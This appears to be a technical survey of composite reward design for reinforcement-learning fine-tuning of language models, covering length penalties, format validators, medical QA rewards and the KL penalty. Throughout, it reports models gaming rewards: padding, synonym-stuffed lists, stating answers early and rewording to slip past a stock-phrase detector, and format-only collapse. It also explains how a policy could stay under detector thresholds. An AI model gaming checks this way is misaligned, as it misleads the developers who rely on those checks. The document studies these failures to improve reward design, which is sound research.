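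The starting model, IberianLLM-7B-Instruct, did something similar on a larger scale when it failed to end some of its outputs. When the researchers compared these outputs with truncated versions, the full versions often had higher SARI scores. The extra text could lower the score for deletion, but it also gave more chances to match words in the reference, which raised the scores for adding and keeping. Training on SARI alone would have risked teaching the model to run on every time.

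The complete reward is:

```
reward = max(0, SARI/100 − copy penalty) · length factor
```

The copy penalty deducts 0.5 for repeating the source unchanged. The model's average SARI before training was between 43 and 48, so this deduction takes an average-scoring copy to zero. It applies only to exact copies, so changing a single word avoids it. The exponential length factor described above has no counterpart for short outputs, so only SARI discourages the policy from dropping content. Its "keep" and "delete" scores both fall when an output omits words it should have kept.

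The researchers trained the model with GRPO on ASSET, a collection of 2,000 English sentences with ten crowdsourced simplifications each, most of which change only a few words. They trained separate versions on the English original and on machine translations into Catalan and Spanish. They then tested all versions in Catalan, on held-out pairs from ASSET and on 304 sentences from iDEM that experts had simplified.

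| Average SARI | Before training | Trained on English | Trained on Catalan | Trained on Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET, in Catalan | 47.75 | 50.41 | 50.42 | 49.77 |
| iDEM | 43.31 | 44.50 | 42.82 | 42.47 |

The run-on outputs disappeared. Almost half of the outputs triggered the length penalty at the start, but only 0–5% did by the end. No run left out the length factor, but because SARI alone often favored the longer text, the factor is by far the most likely cause.

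It is harder to tell whether the simplifications got better. The ASSET gains may be partly an artifact, because the same source sentence can appear in both the training and test pairs with different references. On iDEM, only the model trained on English improved significantly, by 1.19 points (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 2.20). Each result comes from one training run. The models were also trained on SARI, the same metric used to measure quality, and according to the paper it correlates poorly with human judgments. However, run-on text may have inflated the untrained model's SARI, in which case the real improvement could be larger than the table shows.

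### Lists of emotion words

*AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to watch a video clip and name the emotions of the person in it, without limiting it to a fixed set of words. The reward compares the model's list with a list of human labels. To avoid marking *joyful* wrong when the label is *happy*, the scoring program first reduces words to their base forms, then merges synonyms, and finally groups related emotions using an emotion wheel, a chart that places specific feelings under broader ones. It removes duplicates, computes F1 on the remaining groups, and averages the result over five wheels.

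F1 normally penalizes extra items through lower precision. Here, a second word for the same emotion is removed before precision is computed, so it isn't penalized. A longer list also has more chances to match a label. The policy learned to write long lists full of near-synonyms, which took longer to generate and were harder to read.

Lian and colleagues tried three penalties that each multiply the reward by a factor below 1 when the list has more words than the reference. The third column of the table gives the factor for three reference labels and six predicted ones. The scores are F1 on the same grouped measure, for clips the model had not seen in training.

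| Penalty | Factor for n predicted and m reference labels | Factor for m = 3, n = 6 | Score, one run | Score, mean of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1 / (n − m + 1) | 0.25 | 67.60 | 67.74 |
| P2 | m / n | 0.50 | 67.79 | 68.05 |
| P3 | log m / log n | 0.61 | 68.05 | 68.00 |
| None | 1 | 1.00 | 68.39 | not reported |

Suppose that a list of three words scores 0.5. Under P3, doubling the list increases the reward if it raises the score above 0.82. Under P2, even a perfect score would only leave the reward unchanged, and under P1, doubling can never increase the reward.

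All three penalties stopped the overlong lists and lowered the score by less than one point. P1 also led to what the paper calls reward degradation, and the researchers recommend P2 or P3, which scored almost the same over three runs. The version without a penalty scored highest, but the measure ignores synonyms, so removing them doesn't raise the score, and the results understate the value of all three penalties. The earlier AffectGPT model, trained without reinforcement learning, scored 62.52, so the versions with penalties kept most of the gain over it.

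P3 is the most lenient of the three in the example, but not in every case. When a clip's reference has only one label, log m is zero, so any second word reduces the reward to zero, whereas P1 and P2 would both halve it. P3 is also slightly stricter than P2 when there are two reference labels and three predictions (0.63 versus 0.67).

### What a word count leaves open

A length term removes the reward for adding words, but the policy can still choose words for their chance of matching. Within the limit, it could write a dense list of likely keywords instead of sentences. *Cars foreign like people* has the same length as the reference *people like foreign cars* and perfect single-word precision and recall, so ROUGE-1 would give it a perfect score. BLEU would give it a low score because no pair of neighboring words matches. For prose under a length limit, this exploit is inferred from the formulas,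 not observed. Earlier findings make it plausible, since policies trained on keyword recall packed their answers with keywords when length was unrestricted, and BERTScore often scored texts full of matching words above real summaries.

Length terms can suppress useful text, though the direct evidence for this comes from reasoning tasks. In the CountDown experiment, responses became shorter and performance suffered. For answers scored against a reference, the loss of correct detail is still an inference. It should be most likely under a one-sided penalty, because a policy that can't control its length precisely can avoid the penalty by writing less. The slightly lower emotion scores with penalties are consistent with this, since a shorter list may omit a correct label. But this evidence is weak, because the differences are less than a point and the version without a penalty was run only once.

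A third weakness is that the reference may be the wrong length for the prompt. This probably hurt the *BLEUBERI* run with Gemini's overlong references, though the sets of references differed in more than length. The emotion model had a similar problem on sentiment analysis, where "positive" or "negative" is enough. It scored up to 1.9 points lower than its predecessor when given audio, video and text, which Lian and colleagues partly attribute to its habit of naming several finer emotions. The length penalty was tied to the training task's longer reference lists and had not trained the model to answer with one word when appropriate.

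The Catalan reward can vary widely depending on which reference is used. Each ASSET sentence has ten simplifications, and training pairs the sentence with one of them at a time. A 24-word output would keep its full reward against a 20-word reference but only 14% of it against a 16-word one, even though both references simplify the same sentence. The problem is larger for the user simulator, since a person could plausibly have answered the same message in five words or in fifty. Both problems follow from the formulas, and neither paper reports measuring how much harm they do.

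The last weakness is that a policy may learn to write up to the limit of the permitted range. Length isn't penalized inside a tolerance band, so each extra word that might match the reference can still raise a recall-based score, until the penalty outweighs the gain. Answers would probably then be about twice the reference length under the visual-memory formula, or five words too long under the Catalan one. This too is an inference. The Catalan policy did learn to stay within its limit, but the trigger rate would be 0–5% whether outputs ended naturally or were padded with exactly five extra words. A plot of output length minus reference length would distinguish the two, because padding to the limit would produce a spike at five.

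## What do format validators and rule-based checks add, and what do they miss?

Format validators and other rule-based checks make outputs usable and can suppress exploits the designer has already seen. But policies can learn to pass these checks without writing better text. In one small experiment, a reward for format alone produced perfect format and almost no correct answers. The checks also cover only part of a long output and have no effect on the quality of the rest.

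### How a program computes the common checks

Designers often ask the model to put each part of its output between *tags*, short labels that open and close a block. A program can then check the format by searching the text for the tags. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an influential report on training models to reason, gave equal weight to a reward for a correct answer and a reward for placing the reasoning between such tags. *Jigsaw-R1* (2025), which trains models on picture puzzles, gives 0.5 if every tag appears exactly once, the tags are in the right order, and the program can extract an answer. Otherwise it gives 0.

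The video role-playing project by Wang and colleagues uses a graded version. Its three blocks need six tags:

```
+0.5 for each tag that appears exactly once, −0.5 for each that does not
+1.0 if the blocks come in the required order
+0.5 if the output starts with the first tag, −1.0 if not
+0.5 if the output ends with the last tag, −1.0 if not
```

A perfect output scores 5. An output missing only the tag that closes the reasoning block scores 3, but an all-or-nothing rule would give it 0, the same as an output with no tags. Partial credit matters early in training, when every output in a GRPO group may fail an all-or-nothing rule, so the policy gets no signal about format.

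Stricter rules can harm training. *PrAg-PO* (2026), which studies mathematical reasoning, tried to stop the model from running on into gibberish by allowing fewer than 70 characters after the final answer. This rule could make training collapse early, and simple format rewards added to the main reward often worked best.

To check the language of an output, a program can use a classifier that estimates which language a text is in. Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonXL*, trained two small models to reason in German, Italian, Spanish or French instead of English. A classifier called fastText scores the reasoning and the rest of the output separately:

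```
language = 0.6 · score(reasoning) + 0.4 · score(rest of the output)
reward   = 1.0 · correct + 0.2 · language + 0.1 · format + 0.3 · repetition
```

An output that reasons in English and answers in German loses about 0.12 in reward. If reasoning in English raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 12 percentage points, the policy would get a higher reward by returning to English. The researchers reduced this risk by first fine-tuning the models on translated reasoning, so most outputs were already in the target language when reinforcement learning began.

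The repetition term runs from −1 to 0. It adds up penalties for sequences of one to five tokens that repeat back to back, for any single token that makes up more than 15% of the text, and for any character that occurs four or more times in a row. The program then divides the total by the square root of the text's length. These counts catch a model stuck in a loop. They miss a paragraph that restates an earlier point in new words, and they can miss a sentence repeated verbatim after other text. They can also slightly penalize legitimate text, such as the number 10000, which contains four zeros in a row.

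When a task has an exact answer, the checking program first has to find the model's answer in the longer text. Gurgurov and colleagues take the last expression the model put in a box, test whether it is mathematically equivalent to the correct answer, and otherwise compare the characters. A small 2026 experiment compared three simpler rules on 500 solutions that a Qwen model with half a billion parameters wrote for school mathematics problems. A stronger language model identified the answer each solution actually gave.

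| Rule for accepting a solution | Share of accepted solutions that were correct | Share of correct solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The correct number appears anywhere | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| The last number is correct | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| The number inside the answer tags is correct | 0.96 | 0.31 |

Searching the whole text for the correct number accepts many wrong solutions, because that number can turn up in an intermediate step. Used as a reward, this rule would also favor solutions that mention more numbers. Looking only inside the answer tags misses most correct solutions from a model that has not yet learned to use them. A format term can therefore make the answer check more accurate by teaching the model to use the tags.

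A format reward can also preserve a step that the main reward does not require. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes a language model trained to judge other models' answers, with one reward for accurate verdicts and another for format. Without the format reward, the model tended to skip its reasoning. Its agreement with the correct verdicts fell from 49.7% to 42.9% on one benchmark and from 79.7% to 77.9% on another, but rose by 1.6 and 2.7 points on two more.

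### How a validator directs the similarity score

In the role-playing project, the tags also determine which text is scored for similarity. The program splits each output at the tags, and BERTScore compares only the answer block, which holds the character's line, with the reference line. Without this split, BERTScore would also compare the reference line with several paragraphs of description and reasoning, and extra words in the reasoning could raise recall.

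A missing or empty answer block scores zero, but even an unrelated line usually gets a BERTScore well above zero, so leaving the block out lowers the reward more than filling it with a bad answer.

Because BERTScore ignores the other two blocks, they need terms of their own. CLIP, a model that gives images and text comparable embeddings, scores the description by its similarity to the best-matching video frame. The reasoning block has its usefulness term, with the penalty for copying. The copy check flags a reasoning sentence in any of three cases:

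- It shares four consecutive words with the line the model goes on to write.
- It shares three consecutive words with that line and contains more than half of the line's words in order.
- It contains more than 80% of the line's words in order.

The penalty is the share of reasoning sentences flagged as copies. Wang and colleagues do not compare meanings, because good reasoning should resemble the answer in meaning. A paraphrase of the character's line can therefore pass. When the line is very short, sentences can be flagged wrongly. If the character just says "No", every reasoning sentence that contains the word *no* counts as a copy.

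GPT-5-mini scored the trained model at an average of 73.1 out of 100 on three measures of role-playing, compared with 69.2 for the starting model and 69.8 for a version with only supervised fine-tuning. Removing the reasoning term lowered the average to 69.9, and removing the visual term lowered it to 72.4. The researchers did not test removing the format term, so its contribution is unknown.

### Two exploits in medical question answering

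*Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) proposes a reward meant to stop two exploits reported in *Med-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). *Med-RLVR* trained a three-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions from medical board exams, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and −1 for any output in an invalid format. The model first learned the format. Then it began to state its answer at the start of the reasoning block, with much less reasoning. Later it wrote out its reasoning before the block opened and put only the conclusion inside.

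Tarek and Beheshti add a penalty for each exploit:

```
reward = 1.0 · B − 0.5 · P_answer − 0.3 · P_structure

B =  1 if the answer is correct and the format is right
     0 if the answer is wrong and the format is right
    −1 if the answer is wrong and the format is wrong

P_answer    = s if s > τ, otherwise 0
P_structure = λ if too many words come before the reasoning block, otherwise 0
```

The program turns the whole reasoning block into one Sentence-BERT embedding and compares it with the embeddings of stock phrases such as "the correct answer is" and "Option C is the right one". The highest cosine similarity is s. τ is the threshold for applying the penalty, and λ is a fixed amount.

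The definition of B does not cover a correct answer in the wrong format, although the paper treats both exploits as wrong formats. If the program scores such an output as 1, a correct answer stated too early still earns at least 0.5, more than a carefully reasoned wrong answer. The reward then discourages the exploit only when the policy can reason properly without losing much accuracy.

The researchers trained Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models with three billion parameters on 1,000 MedQA questions. They tested the models on 200 MedQA questions and 200 health questions from a different benchmark, MMLU-Pro. The hacking rate is the share of outputs that trigger either detector.

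| Model and training | MedQA accuracy | MedQA hacking rate | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Llama, without the penalties | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Llama, with the penalties | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Qwen, untrained | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Qwen, without the penalties | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
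| Qwen, with the penalties | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The penalties clearly reduced measured hacking in Qwen without reducing accuracy. For Llama, the rate fell on familiar questions but rose on unfamiliar ones, and the untrained model had the lowest rate on both. A difference of 0.05 is only ten outputs. The hacking rate uses the same two detectors as the reward, so it does not count new kinds of hacking that those detectors miss.

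Nearly all of the improvement came from counting the words before the reasoning block. After training without the penalties, the stock-phrase detector flagged at most 1% of outputs and the word limit flagged 13%. With the penalties, the figures were 0% and 2%.

Fifteen people without clinical training each compared ten pairs of outputs for format and clear reasoning. Each pair had one output from Llama trained with the penalties and one from untrained Llama. People preferred the trained model's output in 74 of the 150 comparisons and the untrained model's in 25, and they liked both in 35 and neither in 16. The ratio is about three to one, although the paper's text gives more than five to one. The result does not isolate the effect of the penalties, because the trained model had also been fine-tuned. It also conflicts with the detectors, which flagged the trained model slightly more often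 (0.06) than the untrained one (0.03).

GPT-4o and MedGemma, a small medical model, graded outputs for 50 questions. The paper reports the correlation between their scores, which does not show whether gaming declined. On accuracy, it was 0.62 for Llama trained without the penalties and 0.31 with them. On format, quality of reasoning and reward hacking, it ranged from −0.19 to 0.06, so the judges barely agreed. MedGemma also rated one output as compliant even though the output gave the answer before any reasoning.

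### How a policy could stay below the threshold

The stock-phrase penalty is zero until the similarity passes τ, which was 0.5 or 0.6 in the reported results. A policy could stay below τ without learning to reason before answering. The embedding averages over the whole block, so a block that opens with "The answer is C" and continues with several sentences of clinical detail would probably be much less similar to the stock phrases than its opening sentence alone.

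An early answer could also escape the check by using different wording. The paper's example of an early answer is a one-sentence block that names ketotifen eye drops as the most appropriate treatment. It does not use the listed phrases, and its medical vocabulary may make its embedding less similar to theirs. Lowering the similarity threshold would catch more such sentences, but it would also penalize sound reasoning that ends with a clear conclusion.

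Evasion of this kind could explain why the detector almost never fired, even on outputs from models trained without the penalty, or the models may have rarely given their answers early. Reading a sample of the reasoning blocks could show which explanation is right. Rewording has been observed in practice. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues penalized early answers, their model revealed them in other ways.

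The word limit also has gaps. A policy can write up to the limit before the block (45 or 50 words in the reported tests with the new reward), or move its reasoning after the block, where this penalty does not apply.

A later paper, *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), reports different exploits. Its model added rare diseases to every case and gave vague diagnoses that could match many conditions, which the grading model tended to accept. The researchers then compared each diagnosis with closely related but wrong diagnoses from the original case, and penalized it as too vague if it matched most of them. This check targets the content of the diagnosis, so rewording alone should be less effective against it.

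### Training on format alone

The small experiment on school mathematics also tested a reward that ignores correctness. The researcher trained the half-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 100 problems. One run rewarded only the use of the answer tags, another rewarded only a correct answer, and a third gave correctness a weight of 0.7 and format 0.3. The table shows the scores before and after 100 steps, with accuracy judged by the last number in each solution.

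| Reward | Format compliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Correct answer only | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| Both | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

With the format-only reward, accuracy had already fallen to 0.060 by step 20, when compliance reached 0.968. A tagged guess received the same reward as a tagged solution, and a short guess may be less likely to reach the length limit before the closing tag. The combined reward avoided both collapses and lost very little accuracy. Each result comes from a single run with a small test set, but a fall from 0.228 to 0.025 is too large to be a minor fluctuation.

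Format rewards are sometimes less harmful than this. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) found that on mathematics problems, a format-only reward worked about as well as a correctness reward for about the first 15 steps. Learning the format accounted for roughly 85% of the improvement in that phase. Accuracy then barely changed through step 100. The model could probably already solve some problems but not yet present its answers properly, and a format reward stops influencing training once every output passes. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes another model that earned format rewards while failing the problems, and advises against rewarding format on its own.

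### Word overlap and reasoning paths

A rule-based check can test content if the designer has a list of what the text should mention. Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, took such lists from a medical *knowledge graph*, a database in which each fact relates two things, such as a drug and a disease it may treat. A language model wrote each multiple-choice question from a path of linked facts, so the researchers knew which facts the reasoning should use.

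They compared a reward based on these paths with a similarity reward, which measures word overlap with reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both count distinct words, and both include a factor that reduces the reward for repetitive text:

```
similarity = (words in both texts / words in either text) · repetition factor

coverage = path words found in the reasoning / all path words
path     = min(1.2 · coverage + 0.3 if at least two are found, 1.5) · repetition factor
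```

The first experiments trained Qwen3 8B directly with GRPO, and all of these runs also rewarded a correct answer. Before this training, the model's accuracy was 65.0%.

| Training questions | Correct answer only | With similarity | With path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 69.4% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| 10,000 | 67.6% | 65.7% | 64.2% |
| 24,660 | 70.2% | 65.8% | 68.4% |

Kansal and Jha conclude that the similarity reward encourages imitation of style, and that the path reward is better at teaching models to combine facts. The results only partly support this. The path reward beat the similarity reward only on the largest training set, and rewarding only the correct answer beat both at every size.

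The path reward did better after supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning alone reached 70.9% accuracy, and adding reinforcement learning with only the path reward raised this to 79.3%. Using only a correctness reward of 0.1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one raised it to 79.5%. Combining these two rewards gave the best result, 82.2%, less than three points above the correctness reward alone. When the path reward was combined with an ordinary correctness reward of 1 or 0, accuracy fell to 68.0%. The researchers report no run with similarity alone after fine-tuning, so the most useful comparison between overlap and paths is missing.

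One reason a model might learn more from the path reward is that this reward counts only medical terms, while the overlap score gives *therefore* as much credit as *serotonin*. But the path reward doesn't check how the terms are linked. One of the paper's sample paths gives pregnancy as a reason not to use the drug hydroxycarbamide. A sentence calling the drug safe in pregnancy would contain both terms and earn the same credit as a correct one. A response that listed every term on the path without any reasoning could earn the full 1.5.

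Kansal and Jha observed gaming of a simpler "thinking quality" reward. Half of its score came from writing more than 20 characters of reasoning, 30% from using words such as *first* and *therefore*, and 20% from using numbered lists. After fine-tuning, a reinforcement learning run that combined the path, similarity, correctness and thinking-quality rewards reached 55.2% accuracy, far below the model's accuracy before that run. One run is not enough to tell which reward was responsible.

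### The text that no check reads

A model can stop producing a required part of its output if the reward doesn't check for it. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions, rewarding the number of citations, legal jargon and length. They deliberately gave no reward for a correct answer or for the required answer line. That line had to come last, and the model learned to use up its 256 tokens before reaching it. The share of outputs with a proper answer fell from 90% to 11%, and overall accuracy fell from 50% to 7%. The model was right on 66% of the roughly 35 questions it still answered, so it may not have lost much ability. A check for the answer line would have penalized the missing answers, but it could not have told right answers from wrong ones.

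The researchers also tested whether the citations looked valid, using plausible ranges for volume, year and page numbers. Every case name they extracted from the trained model's outputs passed. The test could not show whether any of the cases existed. Checking that would require looking them up in a database of real cases.

Models with a perfect score on one check can still differ widely on other measures. In the experiments by Gurgurov and colleagues, every final model reasoned in the target language 100% of the time. Compared with the English-reasoning models they started from, one Italian model gained about five points of average accuracy, while one Spanish model lost about 12. Most of the Spanish loss came from the earlier fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning recovered only part of it.

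Checking a final answer is more informative in mathematics than in most writing, because a correct answer usually depends on many of the steps before it. A story has no single result of this kind. It can pass automated checks for word count, language, repetitive loops and the placement of "THE END" even if a character who dies in the third paragraph reappears alive in the tenth.

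## What does the KL penalty add, and when does it fail?

The KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from the starting model, works well against gibberish and other text that the starting model would almost never write. It does little against padding, hedging and stock phrases, which the starting model already writes often. At the very small coefficients common in recent runs, it may barely restrain the model, and several teams have dropped it.

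### The best policy under the penalty

The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the probability π(y) that the policy gives to an output y with the probability π₀(y) that the starting model gives to it:

```
KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )     summed over all possible outputs y
```

The KL divergence is the average log ratio of an output's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, taken over outputs sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

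Training aims for the highest average reward minus β times this divergence. For a single prompt, the best possible policy has an exact formula. The reward r(y) equals β · log exp(r(y)/β), so it can move inside the logarithm, and the objective becomes:

```
Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·KL(π ‖ π₀)  =  β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*)

where  π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z
       Z     = Σ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)
```

Z does not depend on the policy, so training can only change the last part, which is best when π equals π*. The ideal policy is therefore the starting model with every output's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled to sum to one. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, describe this formula as standard and point out that two outputs with the same reward keep the same odds relative to each other as in the starting model.

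### How β interacts with the weights

Putting the composite reward into the formula turns the sum of terms into a product of factors:

```
π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(w_sim·S/β) · exp(w_fmt·F/β) · exp(w_chk·C/β) · exp(−w_len·L/β)
```

Each reward term reweights the outputs separately. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) applies the same decomposition to a reward that is part true quality and part spurious, and the spurious part becomes a separate factor. Only the ratios of the weights to β matter, so doubling every weight has the same effect as halving β.

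Suppose padding raises the weighted similarity score by 0.06 and a length penalty deducts 0.05. The table shows how many times more likely the ideal policy makes the padded output, relative to an unpadded one.

| β | Without the length penalty (+0.06) | With the length penalty (+0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.04 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 403 | 2.7 |
| 0.001 | e⁶⁰, about 10²⁶ | 22,000 |

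A length penalty that is slightly too small is nearly good enough at β = 0.1, but it fails at β = 0.001, where even a net reward gain of 0.01 makes the padded output 22,000 times more likely. When β is very small, a composite reward therefore has to score the exploit below honest text.

No real run gets close to a factor of e⁶⁰. Each update changes the policy only a little, so when β is very small, the length of training is the main restraint on the model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001, which is not unusual, for their user simulator. There, one extra point from the judge adds about 0.17 to the reward, which is a factor of e¹⁶⁷ under the ideal policy. They capped the judge's score because in preliminary experiments the policy had learned to get higher scores for human-likeness than real people did.

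The equivalence between weights and β does not hold in standard GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation, so doubling every weight leaves the advantages unchanged. In units of reward, the effective β is roughly β times that standard deviation. With β = 0.04 and rewards that typically differ by 0.05, the penalty is about as strong as β = 0.002 in the formula, and the padding gains a factor of about e³⁰. This is approximate because the spread changes during training, but it suggests that the penalty is weakest where the outputs score almost the same, as they often do with similarity scores.

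### Why the same β can mean different things

Implementations also differ in whether they sum the KL penalty over tokens or average it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a per-token version, in which the model receives the reward once, at the end of the output, while the penalty accumulates with each token. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which trains a model for catalytic materials, divides the total penalty by the number of tokens, making it 200 times smaller for a 200-token output.

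Averaging the KL penalty over tokens weakens it only if the reward term isn't averaged too. The usual GRPO formula averages both, so their balance doesn't change.

Projects can also estimate the KL differently. *AutoRule* (2025) lists two formulas from one software package. If ℓ is the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for an output to the starting model's, one formula is ℓ and the other is exp(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ. They have the same average over many samples, but for a single output that the policy has made about 148 times less likely (ℓ = −5), the first gives −5 and the second gives +142. A value of β copied from another project may therefore be much too strong or too weak.

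### What the penalty catches and what it lets through

The KL penalty for using an exploit depends on how common the exploit was before training. The next table shows the smallest possible penalty for a policy that uses an exploit in half of its outputs, if the penalty is summed over tokens.

| Share of outputs with the exploit before training | KL divergence | Penalty at β = 0.1 | Penalty at β = 0.001 |
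|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 6.2 | 0.62 | 0.0062 |
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.0016 |
| 25% | 0.14 | 0.014 | 0.0001 |

If the exploit adds 0.06 to the reward each time, using it half the time raises the average reward by 0.03. At β = 0.1, that gain exceeds the KL penalty if the exploit was already in a quarter of the outputs, but not in either of the rarer cases. At β = 0.001, it exceeds the penalty in all three cases.

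In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for token sequences that Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, would overrate. The highest-scoring one got 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary outputs from a Llama chat model. But Llama would write that sequence with a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that used it in 1% of its answers would gain about 0.02 in average reward and have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama. The penalty would outweigh that gain at β = 0.1, where it would be 1.3, but not at β = 0.001, where it would be 0.013.

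Many exploits of composite rewards are behaviors the model already produces often before training. Almost half of the Catalan simplification model's outputs triggered the length penalty when training began. Making every output run on would have added only about 0.7 to the divergence, so a KL penalty could not have replaced the length penalty. The BLEU-trained model's "Certainly!" openings were probably also common before training.

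When two outputs have equal rewards, the ideal policy keeps their relative odds the same as in the starting model. So if a check accepts both correct answers and certain wrong ones, the wrong ones' share of the accepted answers should not change, whatever the value of β.

Li, Pandey and Chen tested whether actual training behaves this way, using a tiny model of about 100,000 parameters that answered 64 single-digit multiplication problems. The checking program accepted the right answer to each problem and one designated wrong answer. In the starting model, wrong answers made up 12.8% of accepted answers, averaged across problems. After training without a KL penalty, this share fell to 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share averaged 16.0%, though the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%. At three times the learning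 rate, it rose in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points on average.

This happens because all the problems share one set of parameters. Rewarding a wrong answer on one problem makes it more likely on others, and training on problems where it earns no reward makes it less likely again. An exploit that raises the reward on every prompt is not corrected this way. Stock phrases and padding are probably exploits of this kind in a composite reward, although multiplication with 100 possible answers is very different from writing stories.

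A strong penalty lowered accuracy in one setting of the same experiment. Training without a penalty had suppressed the wrong answers there, but a penalty with β = 0.3 returned them to their starting level, and accuracy was 0.821 instead of 0.978. The penalty kept the policy near the starting model, which preserved that model's mistakes.

### A run in which every score became equal

A developer's blog post, *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, describes what happens when the KL penalty is the only part of the objective that still has an effect. The task was to summarize Reddit posts in 20 characters, and the reward was the negative of the difference between the summary's length and 20 characters. The KL penalty's weight, β, was 0.001. The model was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which wrote eight outputs per prompt.

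Early in training, the outputs turned into strings of random numbers that filled the limit of 256 tokens. The reward favored shorter outputs but was based on characters, not tokens, so a model that kept writing until the limit would score better with digits than with English prose. A string of 256 digits can take one token per digit, which gives 256 characters and a reward of −236. English prose of 256 tokens would run to roughly a thousand characters and score far worse.

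Once all eight outputs had the same length, they had the same reward, so every advantage was zero. Ending one character earlier would have scored higher, but the policy no longer produced any output that short. Only the KL penalty was still changing the policy. It reduced the divergence from its peak to about 0.05, where it stayed for the rest of the run, and the reward remained flat.

A KL divergence of 0.05 can reflect a large change if the software logged an average per token. Over 256 tokens it adds up to nearly 13, which means the policy's outputs were typically hundreds of thousands of times likelier than under the starting model. A low average is also easy to reach with repetitive text, because after a hundred random digits the starting model would probably expect another digit too.

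The developer suggests remedies including a larger β, a lower token limit and a language-model judge that penalizes incoherent text. The same stall could occur in any composite reward whose terms all reach a floor or a cap at the same time.

### Heavy-tailed rewards

Kwa and his co-authors also proved that when rewards have a *heavy tail*, a KL penalty can fail however close it keeps the policy to the starting model. A heavy tail means that the chance of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

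The proof builds a policy that behaves like the starting model except that it produces outputs scoring above some threshold t with probability c/t. Those outputs add at least about c to the average reward. The divergence is roughly:

```
KL ≈ (c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(score > t) )
```

With c = 10 and a heavy tail in which P(score > t) = 1/t³, a threshold of 1,000 means the policy produces extreme outputs 1% of the time, and the divergence is about 0.15. Raising the threshold to 100,000 lowers the frequency to 0.01% and the divergence to about 0.002. Average reward rises by at least about 10 in both cases. Under a light tail such as P(score > t) = e⁻ᵗ, the divergence would stay near 10 at both thresholds.

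Nearly all of this policy's outputs are ordinary outputs of the starting model, so the average true quality barely changes if true quality has a light tail. Kwa and his co-authors call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The theorem requires the reward to be heavy-tailed with a finite average under the starting model. It shows that such policies exist, but not whether training would find one.

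This failure cannot occur when the reward is bounded. BLEU, ROUGE and cosine similarity all have a maximum, as do most format and length terms, so the theorem does not apply to a typical composite reward. It could apply if a designer added an unbounded term, such as the raw score of a reward model. Even then, the evidence so far is reassuring, since the two open reward models that Kwa et al. sampled looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case.

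Light tails alone do not guarantee a good outcome. The paper's positive theorem, that weakening the penalty raises quality without bound, also assumes that the scorer's error is independent of true quality and that quality has no upper limit. Kwa and his co-authors give a counterexample without independence, in which a scorer rates very good and very bad outputs exactly but makes large errors in both directions on middling ones. The highest scores then go to middling outputs that the scorer overrates, and selecting for the score eventually yields average quality. Similarity scores violate independence, since an excellent answer in different words scores low and a padded one scores high.

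The main later reply replaces the KL divergence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the Rényi divergence of order α:

```
D_α(π ‖ π₀) = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ π(y) · ( π(y) / π₀(y) )^(α−1)      with α > 1
```

The penalty now depends on a power of the probability ratio, not only its logarithm, so it grows far more when a rare output becomes much likelier. For a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards, a fixed limit on this divergence provably also limits the gain in reward. The best policy now drops every output whose reward is below some threshold and weights the rest by (reward − threshold)^(1/(α−1)). With α = 2 and a threshold of 0.30, an output scoring 0.56 gets 1.3 times the weight of one scoring 0.50.

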